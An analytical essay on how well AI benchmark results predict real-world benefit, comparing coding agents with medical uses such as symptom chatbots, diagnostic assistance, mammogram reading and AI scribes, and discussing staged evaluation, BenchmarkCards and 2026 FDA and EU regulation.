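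Some clinical uses of language models depend less on a change in treatment. AI scribes, which write a clinician's notes from the conversation with the patient, can reduce the clinician's workload. In a comparison with the usual ways of writing notes, summarized by Xi (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, two scribes both improved some measures of burnout but had mixed effects on the time spent on notes. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*, describes another study in which patients reported better consultations after receiving AI-written summaries in plain language before seeing a neurosurgeon. Researchers can measure these benefits more easily than better health because they can ask clinicians and patients soon afterward. But the scribes also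 made clinically significant mistakes, which could affect treatment at a later visit.

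## Is the dividing line between fields or between tasks?

Raman and colleagues separate sandboxable fields such as coding from fields such as healthcare, where patients' behavior shapes the result. If the field is what matters, more of a benchmark score should survive in software than in medicine. A rough way to compare them is:

surviving share = result in real use / benchmark result

The table applies this to METR's study with maintainers and to the two questions in the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues.

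| Task | Benchmark result | Result in real use | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing code | Patches that pass the tests | Maintainers would accept about half of them | About 50% |
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | At most 36% |
| Choosing the right disposition | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | At most 79% |

The two medical tasks differ from each other more than either differs from the coding task, even though the same people used the same chatbots for both. But we can't use the percentages to rank the tasks, because each depends on choices the researchers made.

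METR allowed for the fact that its maintainers accepted only 68% of human programmers' patches. Without that allowance, the share for code would be about a third (0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34), slightly below the share for naming conditions. The figure for dispositions makes no allowance for luck. Random guessing would get 20% right, and measured from that starting point, the surviving share falls from 79% to 67%:

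(44.2 − 20) / (56.3 − 20) = 0.67

The graders also applied different standards. Maintainers could reject a working patch for its style, while an answer in the Oxford trial needed only one relevant condition. And the newest model METR tested came out about a year after the Oxford researchers collected their data.

The studies also differ in what counts as real use. The Oxford figures measure what people decided after talking to a model, while METR's figure measures what experts thought of a model's work. The nearest medical equivalent to METR's figure is a physician's review of AI advice. In the Penda trial in Kenya, physicians rated 92% of the tool's red-alert responses safe and appropriate, so by that standard medicine would look better than software. A software study like the Oxford trial would follow people who use the repaired login page and count lockouts and break-ins, but researchers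 rarely judge coding models by their effect on the software's users.

Even when most of a model's benchmark accuracy carries over to real use, the AI may not have helped. On dispositions, participants with a chatbot kept most of the models' accuracy but did no better than people without one.

### Other explanations for the contrast

Software and medicine also differ in ways that aren't obviously related to sandboxes. Patients often can't check an AI's answer as developers can, more training effort has gone into coding, and errors in medicine are more serious and face stricter rules.

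Trials with physicians can test the first explanation, because physicians can judge medical advice far better than most patients can. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

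The physicians may have used the model badly, whereas the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *From Tool to Teammate*, using the same cases and scoring method. Seventy clinicians pasted each case into a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw its opinion before answering, while others answered first, then read a comparison of their reasoning with the model's. Both groups did clearly better than clinicians with ordinary references.

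*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, and difficult kidney cases. Its 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could each name three possible diagnoses. The last column below shows the assisted physicians' gain over unaided physicians as a share of the AI's lead over unaided physicians.

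| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% | 47% to 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The range for Everett and colleagues reflects their two ways of working and the two scores they report for the AI alone. Their 75% is the clinicians' score on their first answers, before they consulted the AI, not the score of a separate group. Even so, the gains differed sharply between this trial and the first, though both used the same cases and a form of GPT-4. A hospital therefore could not have predicted from GPT-4's benchmark score on these cases whether its doctors would gain two points or ten.

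In the kidney trial, physicians corrected only 85 of 178 wrong answers after seeing a correct suggestion, and changed just one of 69 right answers after seeing a wrong suggestion. Dermatologists were misled a little more easily in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). After seeing an AI's answer and its sources, 46 physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones, and their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another experiment in which deliberately biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice didn't fully prevent this.

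These trials suggest that difficulty in checking is part of the explanation. A developer who doubts a patch can run it, but a physician with only a written case has no similar way to test a diagnosis. This explanation overlaps with sandboxability, because a quick check is one of the properties that make work sandboxable. Checking also takes time. The developers in METR's first trial could run all their code, but AI still slowed them down.

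The loss between an AI alone and a person using it isn't specific to medicine either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review of 106 experiments in many fields. People with AI usually did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse, by an average of 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. A written case is sandboxable, since it is easy to copy and contains all the information from the start, but physicians can still lose much of a model's accuracy on it simply because they make the final decision.

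The second explanation, training effort, has some support. One open dataset alone contains 258,000 attempts at coding tasks, each checked by real tests, according to *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026). Medical AI models get no comparable practice with real patients, and the 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) notes that privacy rules limit AI laboratories' access to clinical data.

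But a lack of medical training can't explain most of the Oxford result, because the models did so well when given the full descriptions. It might explain why they were poor at asking for missing details. Even then, the difference in training would partly result from sandboxability, because executable tests make it so cheap to train coding models.

Wu and colleagues also found that a well-trained model's advice doesn't help much if doctors leave it out of their plans. They gave 101 physicians questions like those that family doctors send to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems alone. Physicians often omitted appropriate steps that the model had suggested. Adding all of the model's suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced plans that outscored both the physicians' originals and the model's. The physicians'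 plans and the model's therefore each contained useful steps that the other lacked.

The third explanation, costly errors and strict rules, explains slow adoption better than it explains lost accuracy. In *AI for Healthcare*, Reiter lists obstacles to using AI in clinics, including a lack of randomized trials, a poor return compared with other purchases, and tools that don't fit how clinicians work. None of these applied in the Oxford trial, where nobody was ill and participants could follow or ignore the advice. Regulatory approval doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators had cleared for diagnosis. Physicians using it finished each case faster but were no more accurate.

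Because the stakes are high, people in medicine expect randomized trials that track participants' decisions and health, while a software company can release a coding tool after testing it on benchmarks and getting feedback from its own engineers. Medical AI's failures are therefore more likely to become public, which probably makes the difference between the fields look larger than it is.

### Mammograms, clinical notes and billing codes

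If the type of task matters more than the field, some medical benchmarks should predict real use well. Benchmarks for reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, are good candidates. The patient doesn't have to describe anything to the AI. The hospital stores the image, so an AI can read an exact copy years later, when the patient's medical record usually shows whether she developed cancer.

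Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, used old images in this way. They collected earlier mammograms from 429 Swedish women with interval cancers, which doctors had diagnosed after a screening that found nothing. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and two radiologists checked whether the system had marked the right place.

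A later study in Norway, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared AI risk scores with women's later diagnoses. Given a random pair of women, one with cancer and one without, the AI would score the woman with cancer higher about 93% of the time. This kind of test resembles SWE-bench, but uses old images instead of old code and later diagnoses instead of hidden tests.

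MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, then tested AI in ordinary screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those the AI scored as highest risk. The AI also marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the trial's earlier results for detection and workload.

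| MASAI result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The trial ruled out a 20% increase in interval cancers, but the apparent decrease in them could be due to chance. It didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Still, an AI that could find cancers in stored images also helped radiologists find more of them in practice, which is much better evidence of transfer than anything in the Oxford trial.

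Progress on stored images may not carry over as well. In the Norwegian study, a newer version of the AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The improvement on cancers that radiologists already find could make it safer to use one radiologist instead of two, but it's weaker evidence that the newer version would find cancers that two radiologists miss.

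Colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, gives similar evidence. Sánchez describes a trial in which AI that marked suspicious areas on the screen raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. But a benchmark of stored images can't measure how doctors' performance changes after they have used AI for months. In one before-and-after study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterward, though such a study can't rule out other causes.

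Sánchez concludes that AI helps clinicians with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The claim about detection has good support, but the claim about diagnosis rests only on Goh and colleagues' trial. The kidney trial and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* are evidence against it. In the latter, AI assistance raised physicians' adjusted diagnostic accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. A sharper distinction is between tasks for which the relevant information is already recorded and tasks for which someone still has to obtain it.

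Paperwork is a more complicated case. *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works* (Krishnan, 2026) describes two benchmarks from the evaluation company Vals AI. In one, models turn a conversation between a doctor and a patient into a clinical note, and the best model scored 88%. In the other, models assign the diagnosis codes that US hospitals use for billing, and the best scored 56%. Both use real patients' records with identifying details removed.

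Billing codes are at least as easy to test as notes, because the record is complete and certified coders can supply the right answer. They are harder for models because strict rules determine which code takes priority when a patient has several conditions. Sandboxability affects how well a score predicts real use, not how high the score is. A score of 56% could accurately estimate how a model would do in a billing office, though Krishnan reports no results from one.

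High benchmark scores for writing notes have so far led to only modest time savings. Reiter cites a 2022 study in which an AI scribe reduced doctors' writing time by 9% in routine use. In a 2025 study, the best scribe tested reduced it by 9.5%, although language models had improved greatly in between. The studies involved different clinicians and products, so they don't prove that progress stopped. Reiter plausibly attributes the small savings to doctors still having to read and check every note. If doctors spend 10% of their day writing notes, a 9% saving is less than 1% of their working time. A scribe can therefore write notes almost as well as its benchmark score suggests and still save very little time.

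### Vague requests, design choices and upkeep

Software also has tasks where the relevant information isn't on record. SWE-bench gives the model a written issue, usually from someone who took the trouble to describe the problem. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared such issues with 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. Of the real requests, 88% contained only the problem or the desired feature, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks.

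Kim and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite 381 benchmark tasks in the style of the real requests, without changing the problem or its tests. Across seven models, the average success rate fell by 6.4 points, from about 47% to 40%. Stating how the program should behave once fixed raised success on bug repairs by eight points. Including steps to reproduce the bug, which programmers often ask for, made no measurable difference. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, though several scores were close enough that this could be chance.

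This allows a fairer comparison with medicine, because only the wording changes and nobody has to act on the answer. The coding models kept about 86% of their original score. When Raman and colleagues replaced doctors' descriptions with single messages from participants, accuracy on conditions fell from 95% to 83%, so the medical models kept 87%. The medical models lost more in absolute terms, and the methods differ too much for the one-point difference to be meaningful, but vague wording seems to reduce scores by a similar proportion in both fields.

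Models can recover some of what a request leaves out by asking questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), ambiguous instructions sharply reduced the share of programs that worked, and letting models ask for clarification recovered part of the loss. *TestJack* (2026) found missing requirements in 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, even though its creators had written and reviewed the instructions themselves.

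*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole commissions, using 100 jobs adapted from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request for new software, questioned a simulated client, and then had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing all the tests on 67% of the jobs. In a separate check, it scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, so many of its failures probably came from building the software rather than from misunderstanding the request.

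The simulated client was also unusually helpful. It had the complete requirements, and a second language model checked its replies for mistakes and omissions. Real clients may not know what they want until they see a first version. In the original conversations where clients added requirements later, about three in ten of those additions came after the first quarter of the conversation. But a real freelancer can often show the client unfinished work, which the test didn't allow. The 67% could overestimate or underestimate real success, and finding out would require a test with real clients.

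Design choices are hard to test because their consequences depend on what users want next. In a task from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds a tool for searching Python code and later has to extend it to other programming languages. If every part of the first version depends on the code being Python, the agent may have to rewrite much of the tool. Across 36 problems with three to eight stages each, no agent completed all the stages of any problem. The best agent, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages, or 28.1% excluding tests from earlier stages.

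The code also got worse as the agents worked. In about three-quarters of the runs, it became more repetitive, and a growing share of its complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Telling the agents to write clean code improved their first versions but didn't slow the decline. Orlanski and colleagues found much less of both problems in 473 projects on the open web, although those were finished projects rather than attempts at the same tasks.

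Untidy code matters mainly if it makes later work harder. Maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of what software costs over its lifetime, according to older research cited in *SWE-CI* (2026). Pan, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on later work in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), using sequences of three changes from 50 real projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human programmers' earlier changes and once from their own.

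The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. If the tests for all earlier changes also had to pass, the difference was 14 points. Most of that difference came from old mistakes. Two-thirds of the time, the agents' own starting code already failed an earlier test, and the agents rarely fixed those failures while working on something else. When their earlier code passed all its tests and hadn't already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared.

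This suggests that code which passes executable tests is about as easy for an agent to build on as human code. But the changes were small, with a median of 17 lines in the human versions, and a sequence of three is far shorter than years of upkeep, so poor design may not have had time to cause trouble. There is also little evidence about human maintainers. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which developers extended code that others had written with or without AI assistants. The trial found no reliable difference in speed, but it took place before developers commonly handed whole tasks to agents.

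### Sorting tasks with five questions

The table sorts eight tasks by how easily testers could reproduce them. Its answers are judgments about typical cases, so a particular job could differ. The customer-service task comes from τ-bench.

| Task | Can testers copy the setting? | Who supplies the information? | Who decides? | When does the result appear? | Can people undo an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
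| Repairing a clearly described bug | Yes | The issue and the code | A maintainer, with the help of tests | Within minutes | Usually, before release |
| Building software from a vague request | The code, but not the client | The client, over time | The client | After weeks or months | Usually, at a cost |
| Maintaining software for years | The code, but not future requests | Users and programmers | Maintainers | After years | Often, at a growing cost |
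| Reading a screening mammogram | Yes | The image | Radiologists | After up to two years, but already on record for old images | A false alarm, usually; a missed cancer, often not |
| Assigning billing codes | Yes | The patient's record | A coder, then the insurer | Once an expert checks the code | Usually |
| Advising a person about symptoms | No | The patient | The patient | After hours or weeks | Often not |
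| Changing a customer's booking | The booking system, but not the customer | The customer and company records | The customer, within company rules | Within minutes | Usually |
| Advising a client whether to settle a lawsuit | No | The client, documents and the other side | The client | After months or years | Rarely |

The answers to the first two questions predict transfer better than the field does. Mammograms are medical, but testers can copy them exactly, and AI that did well on stored images also helped in ordinary screening. Vague software commissions depend on a client much as a diagnosis depends on a patient. Customer service is in between. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent's success rate with people was about four-fifths of its best rate with simulated customers.

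Sandboxability is still an imperfect predictor. Bug repair has some of the most favorable answers in the table, yet maintainers would refuse about half the patches that pass the tests. Even a perfect copy of the working environment doesn't help if the grader measures the wrong thing. Records can also mislead. Sánchez describes a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when outside researchers tested it on patient data. It was only somewhat better than chance at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. In both cases, though, researchers could find the problem by reviewing stored patches or patient data, which is much cheaper than running a new trial with patients.

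The third question, about who decides, affects the benefit of AI more than its accuracy. In Goh and colleagues' study, physicians had complete, easily copied cases but gained almost nothing from a model that scored far higher than they did. Doctors with AI scribes and developers with coding agents must also spend time checking the AI's work. Even when a task is fully sandboxable, a benchmark that tests the model alone can be a poor predictor of how much people will gain from using it.

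Fields differ in which tasks are common. Much everyday programming starts from files and ends with a test, while much of medicine starts with a person who feels unwell. Someone who knows nothing else about a product can therefore reasonably use its field to make a first guess about whether its benchmark results will carry over. But sorting by field would group an AI that reads mammograms with a chatbot that advises patients, although the evidence for the two is very different.

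The same problem arises in law and finance, which Raman and colleagues expect to resemble healthcare. That is plausible for advice on settling a lawsuit, which depends on how the other side responds. Finding a particular clause in a contract is more like assigning a billing code. In finance, testers can replay last year's share prices to an AI, but they can't know how other traders would have reacted to a large purchase that the AI never made. Raman and colleagues offer no measurements for either field, so these predictions still need to be tested.

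## How should benchmark gains be used where real use cannot be reproduced?

A clinic that wants to offer patients a symptom chatbot can look up benchmark scores today, but a trial with its own patients could take years. Reiter suggests treating benchmarks as screening tools, which can rule out very poor systems but can't identify good ones. This is reasonable, since a model that gives wrong advice about a complete, clearly written case is unlikely to do better with a vague one. To find what the scores miss, Raman and colleagues propose a form for listing a benchmark's assumptions and a series of steps for checking them.

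### BenchmarkCards

The form is called a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers fill in one half, once, with facts about how they built the test. An organization considering a model then fills in the other half for its own setting. In the card for the Oxford trial, the benchmark tests the models alone, and deployment is their use by members of the public.

| Question | Designers' answer | Does it hold in deployment? |
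|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Identifying conditions and dispositions | Patients use the model as a medical assistant |
| Who wrote the cases? | Experienced physicians | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do the cases contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partly, because patients may omit or misreport details |
| Does the model get one message or a conversation? | One message | No, patients and the model go back and forth |
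| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient decides |
| What result does the benchmark measure? | How often the model is right | No, the result also depends on what the patient does |

The last two questions concern outcome assumptions, and the three before them concern task assumptions. A clinic could have worked out before the trial, without involving patients, that none of the five assumptions fully holds. But the card doesn't show how much each problem matters. A clinic could not have predicted from it that accuracy would fall far more for conditions than for dispositions.

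Raman and colleagues also filled in a card for using medical licensing exams to predict how well a model would help clinicians choose medical tests. Again, none of the assumptions fully holds. If the cards for most medical benchmarks have the same answers, they won't help a clinic choose among those benchmarks. They would be more useful for comparing an exam with a benchmark such as SDBench, in which the model has to ask for information.

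### Staged evaluation, step by step

Suppose the clinic's chatbot will advise people with stomach pain. Staged evaluation would work as follows:

1. The clinic tests the model on the closest available benchmark and uses the card to list the differences from its own setting.
2. It collects data on the task assumptions, such as a sample of messages from real patients.
3. It measures how much accuracy drops with those messages. If the model misses appendicitis when patients don't mention a fever, the developers can train it to ask. The clinic moves on when the remaining drops are small enough.
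4. It ranks the outcome assumptions by importance and checks whether published studies have already tested them.
5. It tests the most important remaining ones with a behavioral study or a randomized trial. For example, it could record how many patients go to the hospital when the chatbot tells them to.

The second step already requires some patients to talk to the model, because their later messages depend on its replies. The clinic would therefore need a supervised pilot like the AMIE study in Boston, in which physicians watched every conversation. The clinic can also change the setting to make an assumption true. For example, Raman and colleagues suggest reminders so that more patients follow the model's advice.

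They write that once the drop in performance is small enough, the two scores should be about equal and the clinic can safely deploy the model. This doesn't follow, because the scores could be equally poor. If the Oxford participants had chosen dispositions as well as the models did alone, there would have been no gap, but 44% of the decisions would still have been wrong. A small gap also doesn't show that patients do better than they would without the model. The clinic would also need a minimum acceptable score and a comparison group.

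Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated BenchmarkCards, and they illustrate staged evaluation only with data from the finished Oxford trial. Nobody yet knows whether either method leads to better decisions.

### Is the extra testing worth the cost?

One objection is that all this testing costs too much. Raman and colleagues reply that checking task assumptions takes only a few samples from the real setting, and that confirmed assumptions make later testing simpler. A small sample can reveal a large problem. If a model gets 83% of 50 real conversations right, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the clinic would notice a fall from 95% but couldn't rule out a fall of five points. The reply also doesn't cover the last stage, which may need a trial many times larger than Penda's.

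Another objection is that the paperwork would bring regulators little benefit. Raman and colleagues answer that the cards show when a benchmark is valid, which helps regulators decide who is liable if something goes wrong. They add that drug trials also run in stages, and that an organization doesn't have to confirm every assumption as long as the unconfirmed ones don't create a large gap.

That standard is hard to apply because the organization may not know how large the gap is until someone measures it. Expert judgment can be badly wrong, as it was before METR's first trial with developers.

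### When can a proxy outcome replace the real one?

Drug researchers often can't wait for the result that matters either, so they may measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of an outcome such as a stroke. Raman and colleagues note that trials can use validated surrogates when measuring the real outcome would take too long or cost too much.

The treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome, and a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome doesn't guarantee this. For example, heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, two of these drugs suppressed the beats, but more patients died on them than on a placebo.

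An AI tool could improve a proxy, such as the quality of clinical notes, without improving health. In an invented example, a clinic treats 1,000 patients without AI and 1,000 similar patients with it. Without AI, treatment fails for 2% of patients with good notes and 5% of those with poor notes, because careful clinicians write better notes and examine patients more thoroughly. In the second group, the AI tool turns 200 poor notes into good ones.

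| | Without AI | With AI, predicted from the correlation | With AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good notes | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| Failures among them | 12 | 16 | 22 |
| Patients with poor notes | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Failures among them | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| All failures | 32 | 26 | 32 |

The prediction assumes that the 200 patients whose notes improved would have a failure rate of 2%. But the tool changed only their notes, not their treatment, so 5% still had a treatment failure. Although the tool prevented no failures, patients in the AI group with good notes still had a lower failure rate than those without (2.75% against 5%).

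Researchers can validate a surrogate by checking across several earlier trials whether treatments that improved it more also improved the outcome more. For AI and clinical notes, this would take several trials that measured both note quality and patients' health. The Penda trial measured both, but the AI tool's effect on patients' health was too uncertain to settle the question. The answer may also differ between tools, because a tool that prompts a clinician to listen to a patient's chest can improve the treatment as well as the note, while one that only tidies the note's wording can't improve the treatment.

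### Silent trials, limited release and monitoring

A hospital can learn a lot about a system before a full trial by running a silent trial, also called shadow deployment. The system processes real cases as they arrive, but the staff treating the patients don't see its output. Researchers later compare its advice with the clinicians' decisions and the patients' outcomes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists shadow deployment among the methods that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, is considering. The others include tests on past patient data, standardized patients (usually actors trained to present a case) and studies that follow patients forward in time.

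A silent trial would suit a tool like AI Consult. A clinic could run it on incoming notes for a month and have physicians check the red alerts. This would test the task assumptions on current, messy records without exposing patients to bad advice. But it couldn't show whether treating clinicians act on the alerts, because they wouldn't see them. It also wouldn't work for a symptom chatbot, since patients would have to see its questions to answer them.

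The next step is a limited release, in which a few clinics use the tool first, so that a serious fault reaches fewer patients and researchers can see whether staff follow the advice. In the UK, a national commission recommended a staged rollout with continuous monitoring, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The recommendations are not rules, and the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) states that a government response will follow.

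Monitoring continues after release because models, patients and working habits change. The FDA has noted that fixed benchmarks aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in changing real-world conditions, according to Medical Device Network. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes three kinds of monitoring that the agency is considering:

- rerunning benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes
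- having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs
- checking for declining performance as the patients, the data or parts of the model change

These checks could detect that a tool has become worse, but they can't show that it helped in the first place, because they don't include similar patients treated without it.

### What medical regulators required in 2026

In the United States, the rules depend on who uses the software and what it analyzes. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

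- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as the electrical activity of the heart.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional check the reasons for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it.

The FDA regulates AI that reads mammograms as a device because it analyzes images. A tool that comments on a clinician's typed notes could qualify for the exemption from device regulation. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify, but commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT don't currently fall under the FDA's authority, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The agency therefore oversees mammogram AI, whose test results carry over fairly well to real use, but not the general chatbots that people ask about their symptoms.

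By September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The agency has begun a pilot called TEMPO that lets companies collect real-world data without first getting authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

The FDA also published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in August 2026. On the paper's web page, the agency emphasizes that it is neither guidance nor a policy change. Formal guidance could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). By early November, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with wide-ranging advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

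The paper's approach resembles staged evaluation. As Wilson Sonsini describes it, a company would first use benchmarks to test safety, clinical skill and whether performance holds up across different conditions. It would then check how the product performs in real or realistic use, a step called "clinical confirmation" that wouldn't always require a study that follows patients. Both stages would test the finished product rather than the underlying model, because the product's instructions and interface can change the results. The FDA also asks whether companies should sometimes measure a product's benefit by comparing it with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a delayed specialist appointment or nothing at all.

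In the European Union, most AI medical devices already need approval from an outside body under medical device law. They will also have to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. These rules include requirements for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after release. They take effect for such devices on August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them by a year.

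### What coding benchmarks still need

Software teams can rely more on benchmarks, but they still need fresh tasks, sound tests and some human review. A team choosing a coding agent can test it on bugs from its own projects that programmers fixed after the model's training data ends, so that the agent can't remember the fixes. The team should also remove the fixes from the project's history so that the agent can't look them up.

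Someone also has to audit the tests, since OpenAI's audits found serious faults in many tasks from two leading benchmarks. Auditors should sample tasks at random instead of examining only failures, because tests that are too lenient mostly let bad patches pass, and a review of failures would miss those patches.

Finally, the team's own programmers should review some of the passing patches without knowing who or what wrote them. If they accept 50 out of 100, the margin of error is about 10 points, which is precise enough to show whether most passing patches are usable. A BenchmarkCard for SWE-bench would also help by stating that the score doesn't measure whether maintainers would accept the patches.

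### What higher scores justify in forecasts

Suppose scores on a coding benchmark and a medical benchmark both rise from 70% to 90% in a year. On 1,000 bugs like those in the coding benchmark, the newer model produces 200 more patches that pass the tests. If maintainers accept half of them, the project gets 100 more usable fixes.

For the medical benchmark, take the earlier example in which treatment would fail for 20 of every 1,000 patients, clinicians act on half of the correct advice, and half of those changes work. The 20-point gain then prevents one more failure per 1,000 patients:

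20 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

Equal gains on benchmarks don't justify equal forecasts, because the coding forecast has one uncertain step between the score and a usable repair, while the medical forecast has two between the score and a healthier patient. A forecast of developers' time saved would also have to allow for the time they spend on requests and review. This doesn't compare the value of the two gains, since one prevented failure may be worth more than 100 bug repairs.

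Forecasters should also estimate use and benefit separately. Many people already ask chatbots about their health, although the Oxford trial found no benefit, so a forecaster can expect heavy use without assuming that it makes people healthier. In software, developers can try a new model on their own work within days, so whether they use it is more likely to depend on whether it helps them, although METR's first trial showed that they can misjudge how much it helps.

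Reiter observes that medical AI models seem to be getting much better, but with little visible effect on patients' health or on costs. This is a reason for caution, but not for predicting no benefit, because published trials lag behind the models, by more than a year in the Oxford case. Medical forecasts should therefore allow for a wider range of outcomes, and a good trial of a current model should change them much more than another ten-point gain on an exam.

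### The cost of waiting for trials

Patients can also die while a useful tool waits for approval. The benefit in the electrocardiogram trial was about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. If that benefit held elsewhere, a hospital system that treated 10,000 similar patients a year and waited another year for more evidence would have about 70 deaths that the warnings could have prevented.

Public statements usually make this point more mildly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. The UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) presents the commission's recommendations as a way to give patients faster access to AI with proportionate safeguards.

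However, the estimate of 70 deaths exists only because researchers ran a trial. Before the trial, nobody could be sure that the warnings would save lives rather than distract doctors with false alarms. The case for early release is more convincing when patients would otherwise get no care, or when a clinician can catch the tool's mistakes, than it is for a chatbot that advises a frightened person at home.

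The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this for other devices but has been reluctant to do it in practice. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be. This arrangement protects patients only if someone does the monitoring and can withdraw a tool that causes harm.

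Health systems can reduce the conflict between speed and evidence by introducing a tool to clinics in random order. Few can install it everywhere at once, so some clinics have to wait anyway. If health systems choose the first clinics by lottery, patients there get the tool immediately, and patients at the other clinics serve as the comparison group. This takes many clinics, because with only a few, chance differences can distort the results, as they did at Penda.
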